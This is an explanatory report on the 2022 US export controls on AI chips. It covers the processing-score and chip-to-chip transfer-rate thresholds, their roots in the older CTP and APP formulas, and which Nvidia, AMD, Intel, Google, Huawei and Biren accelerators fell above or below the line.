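A slower link does not always slow down training, because a chip can calculate and exchange data at the same time. In the backward pass, each chip calculates gradients from the model's last layer back to its first. The last layer's gradients are ready early, so the chips can start averaging them while they calculate the rest. If the averaging keeps up, the chips wait only briefly at the end, while they average the gradients of the first layers.

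Whether it keeps up depends on how much data each chip has to process. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), or 40 billion operations per token for the model in the example. An A100 running at half its peak 16-bit speed, or 156 trillion operations per second, processes about 3,900 tokens per second.

With 8,192 tokens per chip, the backward pass takes 2.1 seconds, and nearly all of the 1.1-second exchange can happen during that time, even over PCIe. With 2,048 tokens, the backward pass takes 0.53 seconds. Both NVLink speeds are still fast enough, but over PCIe the chips would wait for more than half a second at every step. With 512 tokens, the backward pass takes only 0.13 seconds, so the exchange fits at 300 GB/s each way but not at 200 GB/s.

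Beyond a certain point, processing more tokens in each training step does little to improve the model, which puts a practical limit on the total per step. If developers use more chips to finish sooner, each chip gets a smaller share of that total. It then has less arithmetic to do, and so less time to exchange data while it computes, but it still has to send about the same amount. Fast links therefore matter most when a training run is very large and has to finish quickly.

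The additions needed for a split matrix multiplication are much harder to overlap with other calculations, because the next calculation usually needs their result. Suppose the eight chips share one copy of the same model, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and they process 4,096 tokens together. The arithmetic takes about 0.2 seconds. The 128 additions require each chip to send about 9.4 GB, which takes 0.03 seconds at 300 GB/s, 0.05 at 200 and 0.29 at 32. At 32 GB/s, the PCIe speed, the chips would spend more time communicating than calculating. Reducing the speed from 300 to 200 GB/s would make the whole step only about 7 percent longer.

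For this reason, developers generally split matrix multiplications only among chips with the fastest links between them. For the A100, those are chips in the same server. In its datasheet for the HGX A100, NVIDIA (2020) offers these NVLink connections in servers with four or eight GPUs and writes that the GPUs can then work as "a single gigantic GPU". This is marketing language, but the calculation above partly supports it. Traffic between servers usually goes through network cards at much lower speeds. The 600 GB/s condition is therefore a good measure of how well a few chips can work as one, but a weaker guide for thousands of chips, because their performance also depends on the network between servers.

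### Why a chip had to meet both conditions

Kendler told exporters that the restrictions applied only to chips that exceeded the processing threshold and were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". A high value on one measure could not make up for a low value on the other, so 3A090 did not cover a chip with ten times the A100's processing score and a transfer rate of 599 GB/s, or one with a score of 4,799 and a rate of 5,000 GB/s.

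Requiring both conditions kept the control narrow. If either had been enough on its own, the entry could have covered chips for network switches, which move huge amounts of data but do little arithmetic. It could also have covered fast processors that connect to other chips only through PCIe, as many gaming graphics cards do.

A manufacturer needed to lower only one of the two numbers to free a chip from the control, and could choose the one that reduced performance less. Lowering the processing score slows every calculation, whereas lowering the transfer rate has no effect on speed in the many cases where the chip can exchange data while it calculates. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate for the A800 and later for the H800. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen describes the H800 as a degraded H100 built to comply with the 2022 rule. BIS dropped the transfer-rate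 condition in 2023. *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the controls by the think tank CSIS, explains that the condition had proved too easy to get around.

The test also applied to each chip separately. The companion entry for computers, 4A090, covered a machine if any chip inside it exceeded the limit in 3A090, and did not add up the chips' performance. Eight A100s with two NVLink connections removed from each would have a combined processing score of nearly 40,000, but the entry would not have covered a server containing them.

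### The lower tier

Chips that failed either condition usually fell into the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, which used the same two kinds of measurement but combined them differently:

| | 3A090 | 3A991.p |
|---|---|---|
| Processing threshold | 4800 (TOPS × bit length) | 8 TOPS at any bit length |
| Transfer rate threshold | 600 GB/s | 150 GB/s |
| Conditions a chip must meet | Both | Either one |
| Reasons for control | Regional stability and anti-terrorism | Anti-terrorism only |
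| License for an ordinary buyer in China | Required | Not required |

The transfer rate threshold in 3A991.p was a quarter of the one in 3A090, and the processing threshold was lower by a much larger factor. At 8 bits, a chip needed 600 TOPS to reach the 4800 threshold in 3A090 but only 8 TOPS to fall under 3A991.p. Since either condition was enough, a chip with no fast links could fall under 3A991.p on processing speed alone. In 2023 BIS made these chips eligible for a license exception for consumer communication devices, which suggests the thresholds were low enough to affect everyday products.

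No level between the two entries imposed a milder restriction, such as a duty to notify BIS before shipping. Reducing a chip's transfer rate from 664 to 564 GB/s moved it from a presumption of denial to no license requirement for most Chinese customers.

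## Why officials chose this measure and these levels

US officials had limited computer exports by calculated performance for about three decades before they wrote 3A090. From 1991 to 2006 they used a formula that accounted for bit length and the speed of links between processors. Its replacement counted only 64-bit arithmetic and left out link speed. In 2022 BIS brought bit length and link speed back, in a simpler form, for AI chips.

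### Composite theoretical performance

The 1991 formula calculated composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped using CTP for computers but reprinted the whole method because some microprocessor entries still used it.

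The exporter began with the rate, R, at which each arithmetic unit performed calculations, and multiplied it by a factor for word length, the older term for bit length:

performance of one unit = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The factor is exactly 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The exporter then added up the units, counting the fastest in full and discounting the others:

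CTP = P₁ + C₂ × P₂ + … + Cₙ × Pₙ

Here P is the performance of each unit. If the units shared memory, every C was 0.75. If only data channels connected them, C started at 0.75 and fell in stages to 0.30 beyond the 256th unit. Slow links generally reduced C further, because the exporter multiplied it by the total data rate of the unit's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, with that ratio capped at 1.

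For example, four 40-MTOPS processors that shared memory had a CTP of 40 + 3 × 30 = 130 MTOPS. If each instead had channels totaling 10 megabytes per second, the link factor was 0.5, so each processor after the first added 15 MTOPS and the total was 85 MTOPS.

The 2022 score also gives more weight to operations on longer numbers, but the weight rises more steeply with length. A 16-bit operation counted for half as much as a 64-bit operation under CTP, and counts for a quarter as much under 3A090. The table below applies both weightings to the speeds of the A100's tensor cores.

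| Bit length | Trillion operations per second | CTP factor | Speed × CTP factor | Speed × bit length (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.5 | 1.00 | 19.5 | 1,248 |
| 16 | 312 | 0.50 | 156 | 4,992 |
| 8 | 624 | 0.42 | 260 | 4,992 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 0.38 | 468 | 4,992 |

Under the CTP factor, the A100 scores three times as high at 4 bits as at 16 bits. Had BIS reused that factor for AI chips, the highest scores would have come from the shortest formats, which are the least useful for training. BIS instead made the weight directly proportional to bit length, which removes this problem, but it did not explain the change.

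The bit-length rule in the 2022 notes may also come from CTP. When an operation's inputs differed in length, CTP exporters had to use the longest. The 2022 definition extends this rule to outputs, which caused the confusion over 32-bit running totals.

BIS had to raise the CTP limit repeatedly as computers became faster, by a total of more than 700-fold in about six years. The national security limit for computers was 260 MTOPS until 1998, when BIS raised it to 2,000. A 2001 edition of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the control list, has a limit of 6,500. In December 2003, BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* announced an increase from 28,000 to 190,000.

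### Adjusted peak performance

By then CTP was also ranking computers in the wrong order. Makers of cheap processors had added multimedia instructions that performed many operations on short numbers at once. Counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific capability by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. BIS considered these machines more important for national security. The bureau's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) adds that the calculation sometimes required secret design details, and that experts who had them still disagreed about the result.

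The United States and Japan proposed a replacement in 2005, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously. Adjusted peak performance (APP) is a weighted sum over a computer's processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak number of floating-point additions and multiplications that a processor performs each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. These weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each type reached on real applications. APP is measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor that completed two such operations per cycle had an R of 0.0052 TFLOPS, so its APP was 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT.

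Officials had considered other measures, including a simple count of processors and formulas that included memory or link bandwidth. They rejected all of them because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to disclose even more proprietary data. Sixteen years later BIS adopted a measure of link speed, and it led to the same kind of definition problem in the arguments over how to count the links on Biren's BR100.

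Several conventions in the 2022 notes come almost directly from APP. Under APP, exporters already had to use the theoretical maximum, accept a manufacturer's brochure as evidence that units ran simultaneously, and choose the operating mode with the highest result. The APP notes also stated that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, but the 2022 notes omitted this clarification.

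### The A100 under the older measure

By 2022 the APP limit for computers had risen from its original 0.75 WT to 29 WT. A single A100 was far below it. At the 64-bit speed of its tensor cores and with the ordinary weight, the result is:

0.3 × 19.5 = 5.85 WT

That is about a fifth of the limit. The weight of 0.3 appears to be correct, because a vector processor under the APP definition needs registers (storage slots inside the processor) that hold rows of at least 64 numbers, and an Nvidia GPU applies each instruction to groups of 32. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the weight, or on which of the chip's arithmetic units the exporter counts:

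| Units counted | 64-bit TFLOPS | APP at 0.3 | APP at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units | 9.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Tensor cores | 19.5 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Both together | 29.2 | 8.8 | 26.3 |

The result could be different for a server, because APP covers a whole computer. Exporters had to add up processors that shared memory or worked together through specially designed hardware, but not machines connected by common industry networks. In the practitioner's guide, a cluster of four-processor Opteron servers on an Ethernet network has an APP of 0.00624 WT however many servers it contains. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the original limit, because Cray connected them with its own network.

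The Bureau of Industry and Security listed PCI, the predecessor of PCIe, among the common connections that did not require adding the processors' performance together. Eight A100s connected only by PCIe would presumably have been counted separately, at 5.85 WT each. NVLink is Nvidia's own technology and resembles the proprietary networks that did require adding. If NVLink is treated like those networks, a server with four A100s would have had an APP of 23.4 WT, below the limit, and one with eight would have had 46.8 WT, above it. The bureau's guide predates NVLink, so this is an application of its principle and not an official ruling.

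The older measure therefore had some ability to catch a large AI server. The 2022 entry for computers, 4A090, lacked this ability because it tested each chip separately. But the older measure would have caught the server for its scientific computing speed, not for the 16-bit speed that training depends on. Nvidia included fast 64-bit units because it also sells the chip for scientific simulation. A company that designed a chip only for AI could leave them out, and its customers would lose almost nothing.

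Under the APP rules, a processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has a performance of zero. An accelerator with ten times the A100's 16-bit speed but no 64-bit units would have rated below Intel's 386, a 1980s desktop processor that BIS put at 0.00001 WT. Officials had good reason to ignore operations on shorter numbers in 2006, because they wanted to identify computers for scientific and weapons simulation. To identify AI chips in 2022, they had to count the operations that APP was designed to exclude.

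### How officials drafted the rule

BIS officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they began drafting the rule in the spring of 2022. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) reports that BIS drew on information received from the National Security Council in January 2022 and on 2018 public comments about emerging technologies. BIS also got technical help from other agencies, including chip specialists at the Department of Energy, and asked experts in government and industry how to set the technical specifications.

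BIS also consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, a group of industry and government representatives, about how to limit disruption to the market. The committee had developed the APP formula and prepared the first drafts of the practitioner's guide, so BIS could consult people who knew the older measures and their weaknesses well.

In September 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan publicly stated the policy goal that Kendler later cited in her briefing. He said that the United States had long used export controls to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies, but that for advanced chips it should now keep "as large of a lead as possible." BIS told GAO that his remarks previewed the October rule.

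These accounts explain who took part and what they wanted. They don't include a calculation that leads from the policy to 4800 or 600.

### What BIS said about the levels

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been much more open about its reasoning in 2006. It said it had chosen 0.75 WT after reviewing which computers the Departments of Defense and Energy bought and used, which technology the government could realistically control, what performance countries such as China could reach on their own, and how to treat competing products fairly. It noted that Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, so there was little point in controlling machines of that class. Congress had required the president to report any such change in advance, which may partly explain the detail.

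The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no comparable explanation in October 2022. It asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" would be better. None of the military and surveillance uses it cited requires a chip that scores 4800 rather than, say, 3000 or 6000. A weapons laboratory, for example, could run the same simulation on a larger number of slower chips.

Kendler came closer to giving a reason when she said that the measures covered only the most advanced chips. She added that BIS had kept them narrow to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity," because the chip industry is important to the world economy. Her statement explains why the threshold was high, but not why BIS chose a particular number.

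The control covered a small share of chip sales. In an interview with The Wire China in late 2023, Gregory Allen estimated that the restricted chips made up about 1 percent of the global semiconductor market. The cost to individual companies varied. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that when the government first restricted sales to China by letter in August 2022, Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales, while AMD expected no material effect.

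### Why the A100 is the likely reference point

The best evidence for how officials chose the levels is the letter to Nvidia. The company described it in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing, which *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Mejia, 2022) quotes at length. On August 26, six weeks before BIS released the rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100."

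The main features of 3A090 were therefore in place by late August. The government was using two measures, a chip had to meet both, and the A100 was the standard for each. The government still had to turn "roughly equivalent to the A100" into numbers that would also work for other manufacturers' chips. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the nearest round number below that is 300, which gives a score of 4800. The A100's NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS could use that figure unchanged as long as it wrote "600 or more."

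Kendler would not confirm the connection when asked at her briefing about the letters to Nvidia and AMD, saying BIS could not comment on whether it had issued specific letters. But an independent analysis of military needs would be very unlikely to produce a score 4 percent below the A100's and a data rate identical to that of its NVLink connections.

BIS had also derived thresholds from individual chips before. When it converted some older CTP limits to APP, it found a chip whose CTP matched the old limit, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. For one of the new technology limits, the Wassenaar Arrangement considered which processors manufacturers expected to produce by the end of 2007. BIS gave the example of a 4 GHz dual-core Itanium at 0.0384 WT, and the limit was 0.04 WT. Officials rounded up in 2006 to keep an ordinary commercial chip just below the limit, whereas in 2022 they appear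 to have rounded down to put the A100 just above it.

BIS set the levels close to the highest round numbers that still included the A100, the leading AI chip that Chinese companies were then buying. A lower threshold would have held China further back, but it would have affected more products and sales. This explains how BIS could call the rule narrow while also seeking the largest possible lead.

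Under its letter, AMD similarly had to stop shipping its top AI chip, the MI250, to China, but McGregor reported that it could still sell the older MI100 there. The government evidently wanted to restrict only the top of each company's range.

The processing threshold was only slightly below the A100's score. Permanently disabling five of the chip's 108 processor blocks would have reduced its score to about 4,760, low enough for Nvidia to sell it in China. The chip would have lost less than 5 percent of its processing speed, and its links would not have needed to change. If officials had expected manufacturers to adjust their chips to the rule, they would have had good reason to set the processing threshold well below the A100's score.

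### A fixed line in a fast-moving industry

The Wire China asked Allen whether the 2022 controls aimed to limit China's future capacity rather than cut it off immediately. He agreed, and said the threshold matched the state of the art in about early 2020 and would freeze chip sales to China at that level. The A100 came out in May 2020.

A fixed performance threshold has little effect at first, but its effect grows each year as chips get faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years. If that pace continued and Chinese buyers remained at the level of the A100, the best chips elsewhere would be 32 times as fast after seven years.

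Under the policy Sullivan said he was replacing, officials kept raising the CTP limit as technology advanced, so China received better computers every few years but remained some distance behind. To keep "as large of a lead as possible," officials would instead have to leave the limit where it was. BIS did not promise this in the rule, but it also did not include a schedule for raising the thresholds.

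The calculation holds only if China could not make comparable chips itself or compensate by buying many more of the permitted ones, and if the important uses of AI were still some years away. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, less than six weeks after the chip controls took effect. In the same interview, Allen suggested as one possible interpretation that officials might have thought they had more time to slow China down, and that the new interest in large language models then made the gradual approach look inadequate. He did not attribute this view to any official.

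### What officials expected Chinese buyers to do

Allen later gave a more specific account of the government's expectations, based on unnamed government sources, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). Officials knew the thresholds would stop sales of the A100 and H100, and inferred that Chinese customers would have to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a much slower chip from 2017. The V100 performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,000, or 40 percent of the A100's.

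Officials also considered that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded only one of the two thresholds. They assumed this would take as long as designing any new AI chip, usually several years. By then, the chip would presumably have been well behind the best ones available elsewhere.

On these assumptions, setting the threshold only slightly below the A100's score did no harm. Nvidia had no comparable data-center chip for training that scored between the V100's 2,000 and the threshold of 4,800, and officials did not expect one soon. They were relying on this gap, though the rule did not stop Nvidia from filling it.

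Others had similar expectations. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Nikkei Asia after the August letters that the restrictions could force Chinese companies to buy older-generation chips, McGregor reported. The V100 was one alternative, but the government had also just allowed AMD to keep selling the MI100, which came out in 2020 and was faster than the V100 at 16 bits.

Allen's account deserves some caution because his sources were anonymous and he published it more than two years after the event, when the rule's weakness was well known. Officials who had worked on the rule had an interest in describing that weakness as an engineering detail they could not have foreseen. But the account fits the rule's design. Someone who expected a modified A100 within months would probably not have restricted only chips that met both conditions and set one of those conditions just 4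 percent below the A100's score.

The government had thought about future products, since the August letter covered later Nvidia chips as well as the A100 and H100. But it covered later chips only if they reached both thresholds, which included faster successors but left out slower versions of the same chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also had some reason to expect slower versions of the chips. In the 2006 practitioner's guide, it answered questions about computers that customers could later pay the manufacturer to speed up, and about machines that contained more processors than advertised. Manufacturers were already shipping hardware with part of its capacity unavailable to the buyer. BIS rated an upgradeable computer at its speed when it left the manufacturer, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent could raise that speed. Selling a finished AI chip with some of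 its links disabled is a fairly similar practice.

According to CSIS, officials did not know that Nvidia could do this to chips it had already manufactured. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022 it was clear within the government that the rule would not have its intended effect.

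## Which data-center chips fell above and below the line

The October 2022 test covered the fastest accelerators that Nvidia, AMD and Intel sold, but not the rest of their ranges. The table below applies it to 13 data-center chips. Each score is calculated as the chip's speed on dense matrices times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies, which is the method that fits BIS's own example. Each transfer rate is also calculated, by adding the chip's PCIe connection to its faster links and counting both directions.

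The table's Nvidia and AMD figures come mainly from the companies' datasheets. The totals for the Intel, Google, Huawei and Biren chips are based on announced speeds and link counts, so they are less exact.

| Chip | Year | Best dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Score (calculated) | Transfer rate in GB/s (calculated) | Status under the October 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 at 16 bits | 2,000 | 300 + 32 = 332 | Not controlled |
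| Nvidia A30 | 2021 | 165 at 16 bits | 2,640 | 200 + 64 = 264 | Not controlled |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Controlled |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,830 | 900 + 128 = 1,028 | Controlled |
| Nvidia L40S | 2023 | 733 at 8 bits | 5,864 | 64 (PCIe only) | Not controlled |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 184.6 at 16 bits | 2,954 | 276 + 64 = 340 | Not controlled |
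| AMD MI210 | 2022 | 181 at 16 bits | 2,896 | 300 + 64 = 364 | Not controlled |
| AMD MI250 | 2021 | 362.1 at 16 bits | 5,794 | 664 to 864 | Controlled |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 383 at 16 bits | 6,128 | 800 to 864 | Controlled |
| Intel Gaudi2 | 2022 | 432 at 16 bits | about 6,900 | 600 + 64 = 664 | Controlled |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 at 16 bits | 4,400 | about 630 | Probably not controlled |
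| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 256 at 16 bits | 4,096 | under 300 | Not controlled |
| Biren BR100 | 2022 | 1,024 at 16 bits | 16,384 | 512 + 128 = 640 | Controlled as announced |

Many of these chips get almost the same score in several formats, and in those cases the table gives the 16-bit speed. All the chips marked "not controlled" were fast enough for the lower-tier entry, 3A991.p.

### The H100: far above both thresholds

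NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. An asterisk marks this as the sparse speed, and the datasheet doesn't give the dense speed, so the exporter has to halve the figure. The result matches the 989.4 trillion that Lockwood, who catalogs computing hardware on his website, lists for dense matrices. An exporter who missed the asterisk would calculate a score of about 31,700. The H100 exceeds the processing threshold either way, but the same mistake would put any chip with a true score between 2,400 and 4,800 over it.

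Nvidia also sells the H100 as a slower card that fits an ordinary server slot. Its dense speed is about 756 trillion operations per second, which gives it a score of 12,100. Its links total 728 GB/s including PCIe, so this card needed a license too.

The PCIe version of the A100 gets its 600 GB/s of NVLink through a bridge, a small connector that joins two neighboring cards. Without the bridge, a buyer can use only the 64 GB/s of PCIe. But BIS's transfer-rate condition applies to what the chip has or can be programmed to have, and the NVLink connections are on the chip either way. Selling the card without the bridge presumably would not have exempted it from the controls.

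The H100's score was 3.3 times the threshold. To get below it by reducing processing speed alone, Nvidia would have had to cut that speed by more than two-thirds.

### The V100 and A30: well below both

No version of the V100 came close to needing a license. NVIDIA offered three, with speeds of 112, 125 and 130 trillion operations per second (NVIDIA, 2019). The 125-trillion version, shown in the table, had NVLink connections and reached 42 percent of the processing threshold and 55 percent of the transfer threshold. The fastest version connected only through PCIe, at 32 GB/s.

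CSIS reported that officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, but Nvidia could also export the newer A30, released in 2021. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants* reported that Nvidia planned to divert some of its lost A100 orders to the A30.

Nvidia's claim that the A30 has up to three times the V100's training throughput exaggerates the difference between the chips, because the V100 ran the test in 32-bit arithmetic on its ordinary units while the A30 used its tensor cores in the TF32 format. At 16 bits, which both chips' tensor cores support, the A30's peak is only 32 percent higher. The A30's NVLink bridge also connects no more than two cards, whereas Nvidia designed the V100 for servers with up to eight linked chips. The V100 may therefore have been the better choice for a job that needed eight chips working closely together.

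### The L40S: fast arithmetic, slow links

Nvidia released the L40S, a data-center card, in 2023, while the 2022 threshold was still in force. Nvidia lists a dense speed of 733 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 5,864, 17 percent more than the A100's. But the card has no NVLink, and its PCIe connection carries 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the transfer threshold, so an ordinary Chinese company could buy it without a license.

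The L40S datasheet is slightly inconsistent. It lists a 16-bit speed of 362.05 trillion operations per second, which doubles to 724 trillion, but gives the 8-bit speed as 733 trillion. The chip exceeds the processing threshold either way, with a score of 5,793 using the 16-bit figure and 5,864 using the 8-bit figure.

According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA L40S 48GB PCIe Gen4 Passive GPU*, a guide to a product that Lenovo sells, the L40S outperforms the A100 on many AI training and inference workloads. This is plausible for work that fits on one card, at least when arithmetic speed is the limit. But the L40S reads its memory at 864 GB/s, roughly half the A100's rate, and exchanges data with other cards no faster than an A100 restricted to PCIe. In the earlier example of eight chips averaging gradients for a 10-billion-parameter model, each exchange would take 1.1 seconds, instead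 of 0.12 with unrestricted A100s.

A customer with many smaller models to train, or finished models to run, would give up much less.

Nvidia's similar L40 card shows that a chip's processing score may have little to do with how much hardware it has. According to NVIDIA (2023), the L40 has the same 568 tensor cores and 18,176 ordinary cores as the L40S, and almost the same speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But its tensor cores are half as fast, at 181 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 2,900. The difference presumably comes from how Nvidia configured the two cards. The L40 had the same slow links as the L40S, so neither card needed a license, regardless of their scores.

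The October 2022 rule exempted the L40S, but a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), listed it among the chips that the October 2023 revision would presumably cover.

### The TPU v4: just short on processing

Google's TPU v4 scored 4,400, which is 8 percent below the processing threshold. A 9 percent higher clock speed would have brought it to the threshold. Each chip has six links to its neighbors, and each link carries about 50 GB/s in each direction, for a total of about 600 GB/s. PCIe adds about 30 GB/s. The transfer rate was therefore at or very near its threshold, and the chip fell outside the rule because of its processing score.

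Among the chips in the table, the dispute over bit length could change the result only for the TPU v4. Its score is 4,400, below the threshold of 4,800, if the exporter uses the 16-bit numbers the chip multiplies, but 8,800 if the exporter uses the 32-bit running total. The V100 would stay below the threshold even with its bit length doubled. The A30, MI100, MI210 and Ascend 910 would exceed it, but their links were too slow for the rule to cover them.

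Google probably did not have to classify its TPUs, because it rented them out through its cloud service instead of selling them. The rule applied to shipments of chips, and Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, noted that Chinese companies could still rent computing time from Amazon or Google. Google would have needed a classification to install TPUs in a data center in China.

### Gaudi2: a result that depends on counting ports

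Intel's Gaudi2 connects to other accelerators through 24 built-in Ethernet ports, each rated at 100 gigabits per second. Each port carries 12.5 GB/s in each direction, or 25 GB/s in total, so the 24 ports carry exactly 600 GB/s. Adding 64 GB/s of PCIe brings the total to 664 GB/s, the same as the A100's. The processing score of about 6,900 was well above the threshold, so the standard Gaudi2 needed a license.

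In July 2023, Intel introduced a version for China with 21 ports. The table below shows what each port was worth.

| Ethernet ports | Ethernet total (GB/s) | With PCIe (GB/s) | Meets the transfer condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| 23 | 575 | 639 | Yes |
| 22 | 550 | 614 | Yes |
| 21 | 525 | 589 | No |

Intel's version for China has 21 ports, the most that keeps the total, including PCIe, below 600. Without PCIe, 23 ports would have stayed below 600, so the choice of 21 suggests that Intel counted PCIe among "all inputs and outputs."

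The number may have another explanation, though. In Intel's standard eight-chip server, each Gaudi2 uses 21 of its 24 ports to connect to the other seven chips, with three ports for each, and the remaining three to connect to other servers. A 21-port chip can therefore keep every link inside the server at full speed, but traffic between servers would have to go through separate network cards. Either way, Intel could get below the threshold by giving up one-eighth of the chip's Ethernet capacity, without reducing its processing speed.

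### How the line divided AMD's range

AMD's MI200 series had chips on both sides of the threshold. The MI210 contains one die, and the MI250 contains two dies of the same design in one package, according to AMD's technical paper on the series. The MI250 has 208 compute units, compared with 104 in the MI210, and is twice as fast. It scored 5,794, which was above the threshold, while the MI210 fell below it with a score of 2,896.

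A Chinese customer could match the arithmetic throughput of one MI250 by buying two MI210s. The main drawback would be a slower connection between the two halves. AMD's Hot Chips presentation (AMD, 2022) lists 400 GB/s for the link inside the MI200-series package, while its MI210 brochure lists up to 300 GB/s between a pair of cards. The pair would also take up two server slots and draw up to 600 watts, compared with 500 or 560 for one MI250. These are inconveniences, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from training a model. BIS tested chips one at a time, so it treated the two purchases differently.

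The AMD chips also differ from the A100, which scores only a quarter as much in 64-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. AMD's datasheet lists 90.5 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second for the MI250. Multiplying by 64 gives a score of 5,792, almost exactly the same as its 16-bit score. The MI250 would therefore have met the processing threshold even if AMD had removed every format shorter than the 64-bit one used in scientific simulation.

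The MI210 could be exported even though it is strong in simulation, performing 45.3 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second, more than twice the A100's 19.5 trillion. Tom's Hardware concluded from such comparisons that the government cared more about AI performance than about scientific computing. The figures support that conclusion about 3A090, but BIS restricted large simulation machines separately. A seller needed a license for MI210s that it knew would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS set the threshold for a supercomputer at 100 petaflops, which would take about 2,200 MI210s.

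### Checking the AMD results

The table's results for four AMD chips match AMD's quarterly report and press coverage. In its report for the third quarter of 2022, AMD told investors that new BIS requirements prevented it from shipping the MI250 and MI250X to China and Russia without a license. It named no other accelerators. Fortune (2022) had reported that AMD could continue to ship the MI100 to China, and Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei, reported the same for the MI210.

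The agreement is reassuring but not a strict test of the formula. AMD's list of restricted chips may have come from a letter the government sent the company before BIS published the rule. Also, none of the four chips was close to the processing threshold. The two restricted chips scored at least 20 percent above it, and the two exportable ones were almost 40 percent below it.

The MI250 met the transfer-rate condition of "600 or more" by either of the two link counts AMD has published for it. The specification table in the datasheet lists "up to 6" links for the MI250 and up to eight for the MI250X. Six links would carry exactly 600 GB/s, and PCIe adds a small margin. A footnote in the same datasheet gives the MI250 eight links with a total of 800 GB/s, and AMD's product page also lists eight, at 100 GB/s each.

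A diagram in AMD's technical paper may explain the discrepancy. It shows one connection on each die that can work as either a link to another AMD chip or PCIe. The MI250 has two dies, so the lower count might leave out two connections to the host computer. If so, the 800 GB/s may already include PCIe, and the table's total of 864 GB/s would be slightly too high, though the chip needs a license either way.

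### One package or two chips

The uncertainty over whether the package or the die counts as the "integrated circuit" affects AMD as well as Biren, but in opposite directions.

If each die counted separately, AMD could have exported both the MI250 and the MI250X freely. One MI250 die scores about 2,900, the same as an MI210, and one MI250X die scores about 3,060, so both fall below the processing threshold. Biren's BR100 would still be restricted, because each of its two dies scores about 8,200 and the link between them exceeds the transfer threshold by itself.

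If the package counts as one circuit, AMD's two chips need a license, and the BR100 needs one if it has eight links but not if it has seven.

The restrictions on the MI250 and MI250X fit only the package reading. If BIS applied that reading consistently, it could not count Biren's internal link, and the BR100's revised specification would put it below the transfer threshold. The only remaining question would be whether the eighth link was really disabled. AMD's case makes Biren's calculation look more reasonable, though it does not prove how BIS read its own rule, since the letter to AMD may have settled the matter separately.

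In October 2023, BIS added Biren and its subsidiaries to the Entity List, according to Simpson Thacher, so suppliers needed a license to send Biren any item under US export jurisdiction, whatever the item's performance.

Huawei's Ascend 910 fell outside 3A090 because of its score of 4,096 and its slow links, but earlier US restrictions on Huawei had already cut the company off from TSMC, which made the chip.

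### How selective the test was

Six of the 13 chips met both conditions as announced: the A100, H100, MI250, MI250X, Gaudi2 and BR100. That proportion overstates the rule's reach, because the table mostly lists chips built for large AI jobs and omits most of Nvidia's cheaper cards. The six chips also represent only five designs, since the MI250 and MI250X are versions of the same product. Kendler's statement that BIS had aimed only at the most advanced chips was accurate for the data-center market.

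In October 2022, the processing threshold alone would have covered the same data-center chips as the processing and transfer conditions together. Every chip in the table that was available or announced by then and scored 4,800 or more also had a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s. Companies that built fast accelerators for training gave them fast links because customers needed both.

The bandwidth condition changed the outcome only for products released or modified after the rule came out. It kept the L40S, the 21-port Gaudi2 and the seven-link BR100 outside the control, along with the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China.

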